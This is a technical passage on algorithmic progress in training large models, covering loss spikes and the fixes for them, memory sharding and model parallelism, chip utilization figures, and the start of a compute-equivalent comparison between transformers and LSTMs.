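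Extra depth has helped much more clearly in self-supervised reinforcement learning, where a program learns to reach goals without a person defining rewards. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Javali and colleagues, 2025) found gains from increasing depth up to about 1,000 layers. The weak late layers of language models therefore don't reflect a general limit on useful depth.

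## What keeps large training runs from diverging?

Good initialization, normalization and residual connections let a deep network start training, but a large run can still fail weeks later, after it has used much of its compute budget. Researchers have traced many of these failures to a few quantities that grow or shrink too far during training, and have found ways to keep them in range. When a run fails anyway, developers go back to an earlier checkpoint and try again.

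### Spikes, divergence and their cost

A *loss spike* is a sudden jump in the training loss, usually followed by a recovery. In a *divergence*, the loss doesn't recover, and further training is wasted. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide spikes, which can lower benchmark scores to the level of random guessing.

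Developers regularly save *checkpoints*, complete copies of the model, so that they can resume from one if a run fails. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta used them to train a 175-billion-parameter model on 992 chips. Hardware failures alone forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. When the loss diverged, the team returned to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower *learning rate*, the setting that controls the size of each update. They had already removed parts of the training data that made gradients spike in a smaller model. They also tried replacing AdamW, a common version of the Adam optimizer, with plain SGD, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. This hints at a limit to how well SGD can train such a model, although a switch in the middle of a troubled run is a poor test.

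Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM had roughly 20 loss spikes during training, according to *COPUS* (2026). Its engineers restarted training from about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batches of text around it.

Bad text is only part of the cause. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) found that batches where the loss spiked often contained long repetitive sequences, but the same sequence could cause a spike in a large model and not in a small one, or with one data order and not another. In the experiments in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), skipping the batches that triggered spikes only postponed later spikes.

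The most detailed recent record is *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. It measures how far the loss $y_t$ at step $t$ lies above its recent median $m_t$:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\text{MAD}_t}$$

Here $\text{MAD}_t$ is the median distance of recent losses from $m_t$, and a spike begins when $z_t$ exceeds 5. The largest model has 375 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are used to process each token. During its 450,000 steps of pretraining, the run had to go back more than 250 steps on 40 occasions.

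In the worst stretch, near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. After resuming from the latest checkpoint, five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there again. Going back about 3,500 steps got the run past this point, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. The run then resumed from one checkpoint more than forty times before rolling back further solved the problem.

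The run's largest rollback discarded 4,217 steps. Estimating six operations per parameter per token, those steps used about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, which is 1% of the run's compute and about 1,100 times the compute used to train GPT-1.

Spikes also came with little warning. An unusually large gradient made a spike more likely only within the next ten steps, when it may already have begun. Spikes continued late into training. In *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an earlier model from the same group, the vast majority occurred in the first 40% of training, but in the new 32-billion-parameter model only 52% did. *K2-Horizon* suggests that this is because the new model's learning rate stayed at its peak instead of gradually falling.

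### Attention that collapses onto one token

One well-understood failure begins in the attention layers. The scores that go into a softmax are called *logits*. In attention, each logit is the dot product of a query and a key, divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector.

The softmax turns differences between logits into ratios between weights. If one token's logit is 10 higher than another's, it gets about 22,000 times the weight. When logits grow very large, nearly all the weight falls on a single token, and almost no gradient flows back through the softmax to correct this.

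*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reports that image transformers of around 8 billion parameters diverged after a few thousand steps when trained with the usual recipe. Their logits were extremely large and their attention weights were close to 0 or 1. The largest earlier model of this type had 4 billion parameters.

Their remedy was *query-key normalization*, which applies layer normalization (LN) to the queries and keys before comparing them:

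$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{\text{LN}(Q)\,\text{LN}(K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Ignoring learned scaling factors, a normalized vector with $d$ entries has length $\sqrt{d}$. The dot product of two such vectors is at most $d$, and attention divides it by $\sqrt{d}$, so the logit is at most $\sqrt{d}$. In this model $d$ is 128, so the limit is about 11.

With query-key normalization, the 8-billion-parameter model trained normally, and the team could use more compute to train a 22-billion-parameter model. Compared with the 4-billion-parameter model, the 22-billion-parameter model raised accuracy only from 89.3% to 89.5% on ImageNet, but from 71.5% to 74.3% on ObjectNet, a harder set of photographs.

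It doesn't fully prevent instability. *Deeper Inside Deep ViT* (2025) rebuilt the design with at most 86 million parameters and found that training was unstable without further measures, including more normalization and a penalty on large gradients.

### Reproducing the failure in small models

Few researchers have the compute to study a failure that appears only at 8 billion parameters. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that much smaller transformers fail in the same way when the learning rate is high enough.

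They trained language models of different sizes for 100,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens, at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. To summarize the results for each size, they defined *learning-rate sensitivity* as the average amount by which the final loss exceeds the best one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\min(\ell(\eta),\, \ell_0) - \ell^*\big]$$

Here $\ell(\eta)$ is the final loss with learning rate $\eta$, $\ell^*$ is the lowest final loss across the seven rates, and $\ell_0$ is the loss before training, which caps how much a failed run can add to the sensitivity. Suppose a model starts at a loss of 10.4, reaches 3.0 at five of the rates and learns nothing at the other two. Its sensitivity is then $2 \times 7.4 / 7$, or about 2.1.

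Without query-key normalization, larger models diverged at lower learning rates. With it, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained to a low loss even at a learning rate of 0.3. Sensitivity to the learning rate still rose with model size, and adding layers raised it faster than widening them.

Wortsman and colleagues also found that every model whose largest attention logit exceeded about 10,000 had diverged. They fitted a curve to the logits of smaller models and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would cross this level at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained that model, and it diverged. In a separate test, they forced the logits of a 10-million-parameter network to chosen sizes. Loss began to worsen at about 1,000, and at 10,000 the network did worse than a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone.

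These experiments used much higher learning rates than developers normally do. The 4.8-billion-parameter model diverged at a rate 25 times the 0.0004 used to train the 3.7-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon*. Wortsman and colleagues also studied slow divergence rather than sudden spikes, so their method may miss the kind of failure that repeatedly interrupted training of the largest K2-Horizon model.

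### Drifting outputs and vanishing updates

A second failure affects the last layer, which produces a logit $y_i$ for every possible next token. The model converts these into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{y_j}$$

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss doesn't keep the logits near any particular level. Wortsman and colleagues found that the logits could drift to very negative values late in training, after which the loss diverged. This happened even in a model with 2.4 million parameters.

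The remedy, which came from PaLM, is *z-loss*, an extra term in the loss:

$$10^{-4} \times (\log Z)^2$$

Z-loss adds only 0.01 to the loss when $\log Z$ is 10 but adds 1 when $\log Z$ is 100, so it mostly affects logits that have drifted far. It prevented this failure at every size tested. *Weight decay*, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, also prevented it in the larger models.

A third failure comes from a small constant in the optimizer. Adam divides a running average of the gradient, $v$, by the square root of a running average of its square, $u$:

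$$\Delta = \frac{v}{\sqrt{u} + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. For a steady gradient of size $g$, the update is $g/(g + \epsilon)$, which is close to 1 when $g$ is much larger than $\epsilon$. With the common setting of $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, a gradient of $10^{-8}$ gives an update of only 0.5, and a gradient of $10^{-9}$ gives 0.09, so layers with gradients this small almost stop learning.

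Larger models are more sensitive to AdamW's $\epsilon$ because their gradients tend to be smaller. The signal entering the final normalization grows with model size and learning rate, and normalization divides the gradient by the size of that signal. In a model with 4.8 billion parameters and a learning rate of 0.3, lowering $\epsilon$ to $10^{-15}$ reduced the loss and kept the gradients from collapsing, while raising it to $10^{-6}$ made training diverge.

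### Steps that are too large

Training can also become unstable simply because its steps are too large for the shape of the loss. Take a single weight $w$ with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature. The gradient is $\lambda w$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w$$

At a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 19, each update multiplies the weight by −0.9, so it shrinks toward the minimum. At a curvature of 21, the factor is −1.1, and the weight swings back and forth ever more widely. The weight diverges when the learning rate times the curvature, $\eta\lambda$, exceeds 2.

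In real networks, the curvature often rises during training until it crosses this limit. The loss then jumps, and the jump can move the weights to a flatter region where training is stable again. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows this in a model with only two weights. The loss rises tenfold within two steps, and the weights then settle where the curvature is 2.01, just below the limit of 2.11. The paper lists as an open problem whether loss spikes in large runs have the same cause.

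With Adam, step sizes also depend on the running average $u$. If the gradient or the learning rate changes abruptly, the steps can be too large until the average adjusts. *COPUS* gives this explanation for spikes that appeared whenever its researchers increased the batch size and the learning rate together.

Warmup helps because small early steps let a network move to a flatter region before the learning rate reaches its peak. In the experiments of Wortsman and colleagues, longer warmup reduced learning-rate sensitivity, and the larger models were unstable at a rate of 0.3 without it. *Gradient clipping* is a safeguard for the rest of the run. If the gradient $g$ over all parameters is longer than a limit $c$, clipping shortens it:

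$$g \leftarrow g \times \min\left(1,\ \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

The usual limit for gradient clipping is 1.0, though the OPT team lowered it to 0.3 early in training. In the largest K2-Horizon model, clipping took effect on only 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second, and it did not prevent the 40 rollbacks. Newer methods set the limit from a run's recent history. *CAST* (2026) compared several of them over about 4,500 steps, counting how often the gradient before clipping exceeded twice its recent median. This happened once with its own method, 6 times with AdaGC and 75 times with ZClip.

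### Choosing a learning rate for a larger model

The best learning rate changes with the size of the model, and developers can't afford to search for it with full-size runs. The *maximal update parametrization*, or muP, developed by Greg Yang and Edward Hu, lets them find the best rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a wider one.

A unit adds up $n$ inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, however large the network is. These changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so the output changes by an amount proportional to $n\eta$. To keep this constant in a wider network, muP scales the learning rate of each such layer:

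$$\eta = \eta_{\text{base}} \times \frac{n_{\text{base}}}{n}$$

If 0.01 is best at a width of 256, layers with a width of 4,096 should use about 0.0006.

When Wortsman and colleagues tested muP, the best base learning rate stayed the same as models grew, which made a good setting easier to find. But muP didn't lower the loss or the sensitivity to learning rate, and models still needed query-key normalization at high learning rates.

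*K2-Horizon* used a simpler rule, setting the learning rate in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of active parameters. If only width changes, the parameter count grows roughly as the square of the width, so the two rules agree. Scaling the smallest model's rate of 0.0008 this way gives about 0.00015 for the largest, close to the chosen value of 0.00014.

### Recent practice

Developers now combine several of these measures. The best-documented example is OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its predecessor had spikes in the loss and the gradient, which were more frequent at larger sizes, and the gradient also grew slowly throughout training. Walsh and colleagues concluded that these problems would eventually have caused divergence and made larger runs impossible.

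They tested the remedies separately, using a "spike score", the percentage of steps on which the gradient's size was at least seven standard deviations from its average over the previous 1,000 steps.

| Change | Effect on the gradient |
|---|---|
| Ignoring text with long repeated sequences | Many spikes disappeared, but slow growth continued |
| Same spread of starting weights in every layer | Spike score fell from 0.40 to 0.03 |
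| Normalizing each block's output instead of its input, plus query-key normalization | Spike score fell from 0.108 to 0.069 |
| No weight decay on the vectors that represent tokens | Spike score fell from 0.16 to 0.092 |
| Lowering $\epsilon$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-8}$ | Gradient settled sooner and stayed smaller |

The starting scores differ because the experiments used different baselines. For the second row, the team shortened warmup to provoke spikes. The two changes in the third row worked only together, so testing each alone would have suggested that neither was useful.

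*Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger run without a single loss spike. The model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs.

Moonshot wanted to train Kimi K2 with Muon, an optimizer that had reached a lower loss than AdamW with the same compute in the company's earlier tests. But attention logits grew out of control more often with Muon. In a trial model with 53 billion parameters, they soon exceeded 1,000, the level at which loss began to worsen in Wortsman and colleagues' small network. Moonshot couldn't use query-key normalization because Kimi K2's form of attention saves memory by never computing keys in full when the model generates text.

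The solution was *QK-Clip*, which shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. After each update, it compares the largest logit $S_{\max}$ in each attention head, one of the parallel copies of the attention mechanism, with a threshold $\tau$:

$$\gamma = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{S_{\max}}\right), \qquad W_q \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma}\,W_q, \qquad W_k \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma}\,W_k$$

Moonshot set $\tau$ to 100. If a head's largest logit is 400, $\gamma$ is 0.25, and both sets of weights are halved, which brings that logit down to 100. (The formula differs slightly for some parts of Kimi K2's attention.) Moonshot calls the combination of Muon and QK-Clip *MuonClip*. According to *Kimi K2*, the largest logit quickly rose to 100, stayed there for about 30% of training and then fell without further adjustment.

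Large models continued to have spikes after Kimi K2. The largest K2-Horizon model, from 2026, trained with AdamW on a similar number of tokens and had far more trouble than Kimi K2. Four of the smaller K2-Horizon models used a new technique, *grouped RMSNorm*. Ordinary RMSNorm allows a single entry in a vector of length $d$ to reach $\sqrt{d}$, or about 72 for 5,120 entries. Grouped RMSNorm lowers that limit to about 36 by normalizing four groups of 1,280 entries separately.

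*K2-Horizon* credits this change with much better stability, but its six main runs don't isolate the effect. The largest model used ordinary RMSNorm and had the most rollbacks per step, but the smallest also used ordinary RMSNorm and trained stably. The 7-billion-parameter model used four groups and was the second least stable.

### What is stability worth?

The compute-equivalent gain of a stability technique depends on how well the baseline trains without it. If the baseline trains well, the gain is about 1, or slightly less if the technique slows learning. OLMo 2's new starting weights, for example, made the model learn a little more slowly, which the team made up for with other settings. If the baseline fails at every setting, no amount of compute lets it match the new method, so the gain has no upper bound.

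Many real cases fall in between, because developers can often rescue an unstable run by lowering the learning rate. By Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of about 0.05, the gain from avoiding this is

$$f = \left(\frac{L_{\text{old}}}{L_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/0.05}$$

The gain is about 1.2 if the lower rate leaves the loss 1% higher, and about 2.7 if it leaves the loss 5% higher.

The gain from query-key normalization can also grow with scale. Wortsman and colleagues found that the highest workable learning rate without it fell as models grew. The best learning rate usually falls with size too, so the technique lowers the loss only when the highest workable rate without it is below the best rate.

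Developers can also leave the learning rate unchanged and accept rollbacks. Even if every rollback of the largest K2-Horizon model had undone as many steps as the largest one in its phase of training, rollbacks would have added only 36% to the number of steps. Preventing them all would therefore have reduced compute by a factor of less than 1.4. This estimate excludes short restarts from the latest checkpoint and engineers' time.

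Learning-rate sensitivity doesn't measure this gain, because a technique can make training succeed at more learning rates without lowering the best loss. But researchers can use it to look for some limits on usable compute by training only small models. They find the highest workable learning rate at several small sizes, then estimate the model size at which it will become too low.

The choice of baseline matters especially for QK-Clip. MuonClip's gain over AdamW is mostly the compute that Muon saves. Its gain over Muon alone could be any factor from 1 (no gain) to unbounded, because *Kimi K2* includes no trillion-parameter run without clipping.

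## Do memory sharding and model parallelism count as algorithmic progress?

Around 2019 the largest language models became too big for a single chip, and developers now split each model across hundreds or thousands of chips. The methods for doing this barely change the number of operations in training, so measuring loss per FLOP doesn't capture their benefit. But they affect the cost of training and largely determine how big a run can be.

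### Why one chip is not enough

Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, added up the memory that each parameter takes when a developer trains with Adam and 16-bit arithmetic:

- 2 bytes for the weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise 32-bit copy of the weight, which receives the updates
- 8 bytes for Adam's running averages of the gradient and of its square

The total is 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 175 billion parameters, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, or at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

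That leaves no room for *activations*, the intermediate results that a chip keeps to compute the gradient. When GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, is trained on batches of 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens each, activations take up 60 gigabytes and everything else takes up 24. Developers often store only some activations and recompute the rest when needed. In this example, that reduces the 60 gigabytes to 8 but increases the number of operations by about a third.

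One chip would also be far too slow. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues estimated in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) that a single Nvidia V100 would need about 288 years to train GPT-3.

### Dividing the data and the training state

In plain data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of the model, and the chips average their gradients after each step. In the first of two rounds, each chip adds up one slice of the gradient from all the chips. In the second, the chips share the finished slices. Each chip sends and receives about one number per parameter in each round.

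Plain data parallelism speeds up training but saves no memory. On chips with 32 gigabytes, it failed above about 1.4 billion parameters, however many chips the developer had. Training a model of that size on more text could still lower its loss, but not the part due to its limited number of parameters.

Rajbhandari and colleagues' remedy, the Zero Redundancy Optimizer or ZeRO, removes the duplicate copies. Each chip permanently stores only its own slice of the training state and gets the rest from other chips when it needs it. ZeRO has three stages, which divide more and more of the state among $n$ chips:

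| What the chips divide | Bytes per parameter on each chip | 7.5-billion-parameter model on 64 chips | Numbers moved per parameter and step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $16$ | 120 GB | 2 |
| 32-bit weights and Adam's averages | $4 + 12/n$ | 31.4 GB | 2 |
| Gradients as well | $2 + 14/n$ | 16.6 GB | 2 |
| 16-bit weights as well | $16/n$ | 1.9 GB | 3 |

The first two stages need no extra communication, because a chip that updates only one slice of the weights needs only that slice of the gradient. In the third stage, the chips collect the weights for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, which increases communication by 50%. They can fetch the next layer's weights while still computing the current layer, so much of this traffic adds no time if each chip has enough computing to do.

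### Dividing the model

*Tensor parallelism* splits the matrices inside a layer. The small network in each transformer layer multiplies its input $X$ by a matrix $A$, applies a nonlinear function $g$ and multiplies the result by a matrix $B$. With two chips, the developer cuts $A$ into left and right halves and $B$ into top and bottom halves:

$$g(XA)\,B = g(XA_1)\,B_1 + g(XA_2)\,B_2$$

Each chip computes one of the two terms, and the chips communicate only to add the results. Attention splits just as easily, because its heads are independent. Each layer needs two such exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and the next computation usually has to wait for them.

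Tensor parallelism therefore needs very fast links. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers this way, the chips ran at less than 5% of their peak. Developers usually keep tensor parallelism within a group of closely connected chips.

*Pipeline parallelism* gives each chip, or group of chips, a different set of layers. Each chip or group, called a stage, only has to pass activations to its neighbors, so slower links are good enough. But each stage has to wait for the one before it. If the whole batch goes through at once, only one stage works at a time, so with 8 stages each is idle 87.5% of the time, as *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) explains.

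Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *GPipe*, reduced this idle time by cutting the batch into *micro-batches*. As soon as the first stage finishes one micro-batch, it starts the next. With $p$ stages and $m$ micro-batches, the last stage waits for $p-1$ turns and then works for $m$, so the idle share is

$$\frac{p-1}{m+p-1}$$

With 8 stages and 32 micro-batches, each chip is idle for 7/39 of the total time, or about 18%. Narayanan and colleagues divide idle time by useful time instead, which gives 22% for the same pipeline. Huang and colleagues found that a transformer trained 3.5 times as fast on 8 chips as on 2, close to the ideal factor of 4. The largest transformer they could fit grew from 282 million parameters on one chip to 83.9 billion on 128.

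More micro-batches mean less idle time, but they have to come from the same batch, and the critical batch size limits how large that batch can be. Suppose a developer uses 1,536 chips and a batch of 1,536 texts, and splits each copy of the model across 96 chips in 12 stages. Each of the 16 copies gets 96 texts, and the chips are idle about 10% of the time. With four times as many chips and the same batch, each copy gets only 24 texts, and the idle time rises to 31%. Developers can reduce it by giving each chip several separate groups of layers, but this requires more communication.

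### What happens when the chips double

Narayanan and colleagues combined data, tensor and pipeline parallelism, and compared the combination with the third stage of ZeRO on its own. They estimated how long each would take to train a 175-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, always with a batch of 1,536 texts:

| A100 chips | ZeRO alone | Combined parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | 90 days | 84 days |
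| 768 | 74 days | 43 days |
| 1,536 | 74 days | 23 days |

The combination was only 7% faster than ZeRO with 384 chips, but more than three times as fast with 1,536. Under ZeRO, doubling the number of chips halved the computing each chip had to do but not the weights it had to receive. Communication therefore increasingly limited the training speed, and adding chips beyond 768 saved no time.

In 30 days, ZeRO alone could perform about $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs on this model with either 768 or 1,536 chips, so it had reached a ceiling on usable compute. Both methods compute the same updates, so comparing them at equal FLOPs would have shown no difference.

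The ceiling was specific to a particular implementation and network, though, and Narayanan and colleagues note that ZeRO can also be combined with model parallelism. Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) show in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* that data parallelism, tensor parallelism, full sharding and two related methods are special cases of one scheme. Their software times each transfer of weights to suit the multiplication that needs it. It trained a scaled-down version of a DeepSeek model about 1.3 times as fast as a tuned recipe that included pipeline parallelism. Sharding had been slower than the combined method in 2021, but it was faster in this test, which used newer chips and better scheduling.

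### Savings in memory that a FLOP count misses

FlashAttention reduces memory traffic within a chip. Ordinary attention writes a table with a score for every pair of tokens to the chip's main memory and reads it back. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each head's table has 67 million entries. With 32 heads and 2 bytes per entry, one layer's tables take up about 4.3 gigabytes.

FlashAttention works through the keys and values in small blocks that fit in the chip's fastest memory, and never stores the full table. The softmax seems to rule this out, because each weight depends on all the scores in a row. The solution is to keep a running total. For each query, the chip remembers the largest score so far, $m$, and the sum $\ell$ of the exponentials $e^{s-m}$ over all scores $s$ so far. When a new block has maximum $m'$ and sum $\ell'$, the chip updates them:

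$$m_{\text{new}} = \max(m, m'), \qquad \ell_{\text{new}} = e^{m - m_{\text{new}}}\,\ell + e^{m' - m_{\text{new}}}\,\ell'$$

FlashAttention rescales the weighted sum of the values in the same way and divides by $\ell$ at the end. The result matches ordinary attention, apart from rounding. The chip still computes every score, and computes them again in the backward pass, so FlashAttention is faster but doesn't reduce the number of operations.

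Multi-query attention reduces how much data a model has to store. When a transformer generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. A model with 96 layers and 96 heads of 128 numbers each stores about 4.7 megabytes per token, or 39 gigabytes for a text of 8,192 tokens. If all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values, the total for that text falls to 0.4 gigabytes. Each head still compares its own queries with every key, so attention requires the same amount of arithmetic.

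The memory saved by multi-query attention was easy to overlook in 2019 because, according to Josephson, researchers tested the technique mainly on small models, for which memory wasn't a major concern. The benefits became apparent as models grew.

### How busy are the chips?

If better parallelism mainly made chips more productive, utilization should have risen. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post by Steven Byrnes, lists utilization of 30% to 55% for training runs between 2019 and 2025 and concludes that it has barely changed.

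The list's 30% needs correcting, because *Megatron-LM* (2019) reports it for a single chip. Its run on 512 chips kept 76% of that speed per chip, which makes about 23%. The 55% is correct. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) measured it on 12,288 chips at ByteDance, though with a test model and not in a full production run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same 46% for Google's PaLM as the commenter does. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) adds a figure for Meta's LLaMA, calculated from its reported training speed.

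| Model | Year | Chips | Utilization | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 billion parameters | 2019 | 512 | 23% | *Megatron-LM* |
| 1 trillion parameters | 2021 | 3,072 | 39% | Narayanan and colleagues |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 2022 | 6,144 | 46% | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 2023 | 2,048 | 49% | *Efficient Parallelization Layouts* |
| 175 billion parameters | 2024 | 12,288 | 55% | Jiang and colleagues |
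| 2 trillion parameters | 2026 | 12,288 | about 42% | Fan and colleagues |

The commenter also lists 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips and 39% for Llama 4 on 32,000.

These figures are only roughly comparable. Narayanan and colleagues reported 52%, but they counted recomputed activations as useful work, and the table excludes them. Counting recomputation also raised one run's measured utilization from 26% to 33% in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026).

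Number formats are another complication, because chips do more operations per second in lower precision. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports 34% to 40% of the 16-bit peak on recent Nvidia chips, and uses that peak even for 8-bit training. With 4-bit arithmetic, a percentage of the 16-bit peak can exceed 100%, as *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) notes. The table's 42% for Fan and colleagues' model also assumes a 16-bit peak, of $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second.

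Recent runs can also be far less efficient. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports average utilization of about 21% on up to 512 chips, with peaks of 31%. Utilization has improved since 2019 in the best cases, but it hasn't risen steadily overall.

Total speed, meanwhile, has grown about 860-fold, from $1.51 \times 10^{16}$ operations per second in the 2019 run to $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ for Fan and colleagues' model. The newer cluster had 24 times as many chips, and each had a peak speed about 19 times as high. Better utilization contributed a factor of only about 1.9.

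### Counting the same gain twice

Byrnes argues that most of this engineering goes into keeping utilization steady while chips get faster and clusters grow. In one example, a company trains at 60% utilization and then buys more chips. Communication problems in the larger cluster reduce utilization to 40%. The company's engineers then write better software and bring it back to 60%. They could call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but Byrnes would put it under "more compute", because the company ended up with more chips at the same utilization. Counting both the extra chips and the 1.5-fold gain would count the same improvement twice.

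Jiang and colleagues measured a real case much like this one. With Megatron-LM, utilization fell from 48.7% on 3,072 chips to 41.2% on 12,288. ByteDance's software raised it to 55.2% on the larger cluster, a 1.34-fold gain. Going from the old software on the small cluster to the new software on the large one increased operations per second about 4.5-fold. That figure already includes the gain from the new software, so multiplying it by 1.34 would overstate the speedup as about 6-fold.

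The factor of 1.34 is still real, and analysts can include it by measuring compute in chips. The number of chips grew by a factor of 4, the larger cluster reduced utilization by 15%, and the new software raised it by 34%. These factors multiply to about 4.5. Crediting the software separately is wrong only if the measure of compute already includes its gain.

The case also shows how hard it is to separate engineering from network design. In a test on 256 chips, ByteDance's changes raised utilization from 47.7% to 65.3%. About a third of the gain came from changing the transformer, mostly by computing attention and the feed-forward network in parallel instead of in sequence. Another 3 percentage points came from an optimizer that allowed a batch three times as large. Jiang and colleagues found that these changes hardly affected the loss of a 13-billion-parameter model.

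Byrnes suspects that Amodei's "compute multipliers" contain a lot of double counting. Amodei defines them broadly, including both changes to the transformer and ways of running a model more efficiently on the same hardware, and says that new generations of chips have the same effect. In 2020, Amodei's team estimated that algorithmic progress was about 1.68-fold per year, excluding gains from better hardware and from using hardware more efficiently. In 2025, Amodei guessed that the rate was now about 4-fold per year.

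A 4-fold annual gain sustained for seven years would compound to about 16,000-fold. Byrnes takes Amodei to imply a gain of at least 3,000-fold over that time and finds even this implausible. Byrnes roughly estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer itself, have produced a gain of about 10-fold. Engineering can't make up the difference, because utilization can't exceed 100% and numbers can't have less than one bit.

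The objection is strong against 4-fold growth over the whole period, but Amodei offered that number only as a guess about the present. Amodei also measures these gains in dollars, and such a measure should include better use of the chips. Multiplying such a gain by the growth in operations performed would count that better use twice, so the gain should be multiplied by the growth in spending instead.

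### Three yardsticks

Whether parallelism and memory savings count as algorithmic progress depends on what the measure is for:

| Technique | Loss per FLOP | Loss per dollar | Largest feasible run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeRO | No change | Better if memory is short, worse if links are slow | Much larger |
| Tensor and pipeline parallelism | No change | Better on large clusters, worse if the model fits without them | Much larger |
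| Recomputing activations | Slightly worse, if the extra operations count | Often worse, unless it allows larger batches | Larger |
| FlashAttention | About the same | Better | Longer texts |
| Multi-query attention | About the same | Little change in training, cheaper generation | Longer texts |

Gundlach and colleagues use the first yardstick. They leave FlashAttention and parallelism out of their estimate of FLOP efficiency, but say that tensor and pipeline parallelism make large runs more feasible. This boundary makes sense because they wanted to explain why models need fewer operations, but we can learn little from their total about how much the omitted work contributed to progress.

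Measured by cost, engineering matters, but its effect is limited. ByteDance's 1.34-fold gain cut the cost of training on the same chips by about a quarter. A developer at 40% utilization could gain at most a factor of 2.5, unless it also switches to lower precision. Byrnes applies the same measure to nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks for about $73 instead of $43,000. Byrnes tentatively splits that 600-fold saving into factors of 2.5 for engineering, 5 for better learning algorithms, 6 for cheaper hardware and 8 for better data. The split is a guess, chosen to show that a modest role for algorithms could fit the total.

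Parallelism counts for the most under the third yardstick. Fan and colleagues' model would need about 32 terabytes for its training state at 16 bytes per parameter, so plain data parallelism could not train it on any number of current chips. That gain can't be expressed as a ratio of the compute each method needs, because the older method fails with any amount. Byrnes's ceiling argument doesn't apply here either, since it is about what each chip can do, not how many chips can work on one model. Batch size and hardware failures do limit the number of chips. One of ByteDance's production runs used more than 10,000 chips for several weeks and restarted over 100 times, although automatic recovery kept it training more than 90% of the time.

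## Does the transformer beat the LSTM at equal compute?

The transformer beats the LSTM on text even when both get the same number of FLOPs, a comparison that leaves out the transformer's ability to keep far more chips busy. Its lead seems to grow with compute. At the sizes researchers have tested directly, the LSTM needs roughly 8 to 14 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Estimates that it needs hundreds or thousands of times as much come from extending that trend far beyond the experiments.

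### Early comparisons

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimated that the transformer needed 1/61 of the compute to match Seq2Seq, an LSTM translation system from 2014, but 1/9 of the compute to match GNMT, Google's LSTM system from 2016. Much of the 61-fold gain therefore came from improvements in LSTM systems between 2014 and 2016.

The survey of language-model evaluations that found compute requirements halving about every eight months also compared 103 transformer models with 127 others, most of them recurrent. It estimated that transformers had a reducible loss about 4.6% lower, equivalent to using 7.2 times the compute, with a confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. (The first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper cites this survey for a gain of 60, but that number matches Hernandez and Brown's result, which the survey quotes.) The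 survey's formula assumes that a transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale, so it could not have detected an advantage that grows with scale. The survey also notes that 7.2 may be too low if the transformer helped developers use more compute productively.

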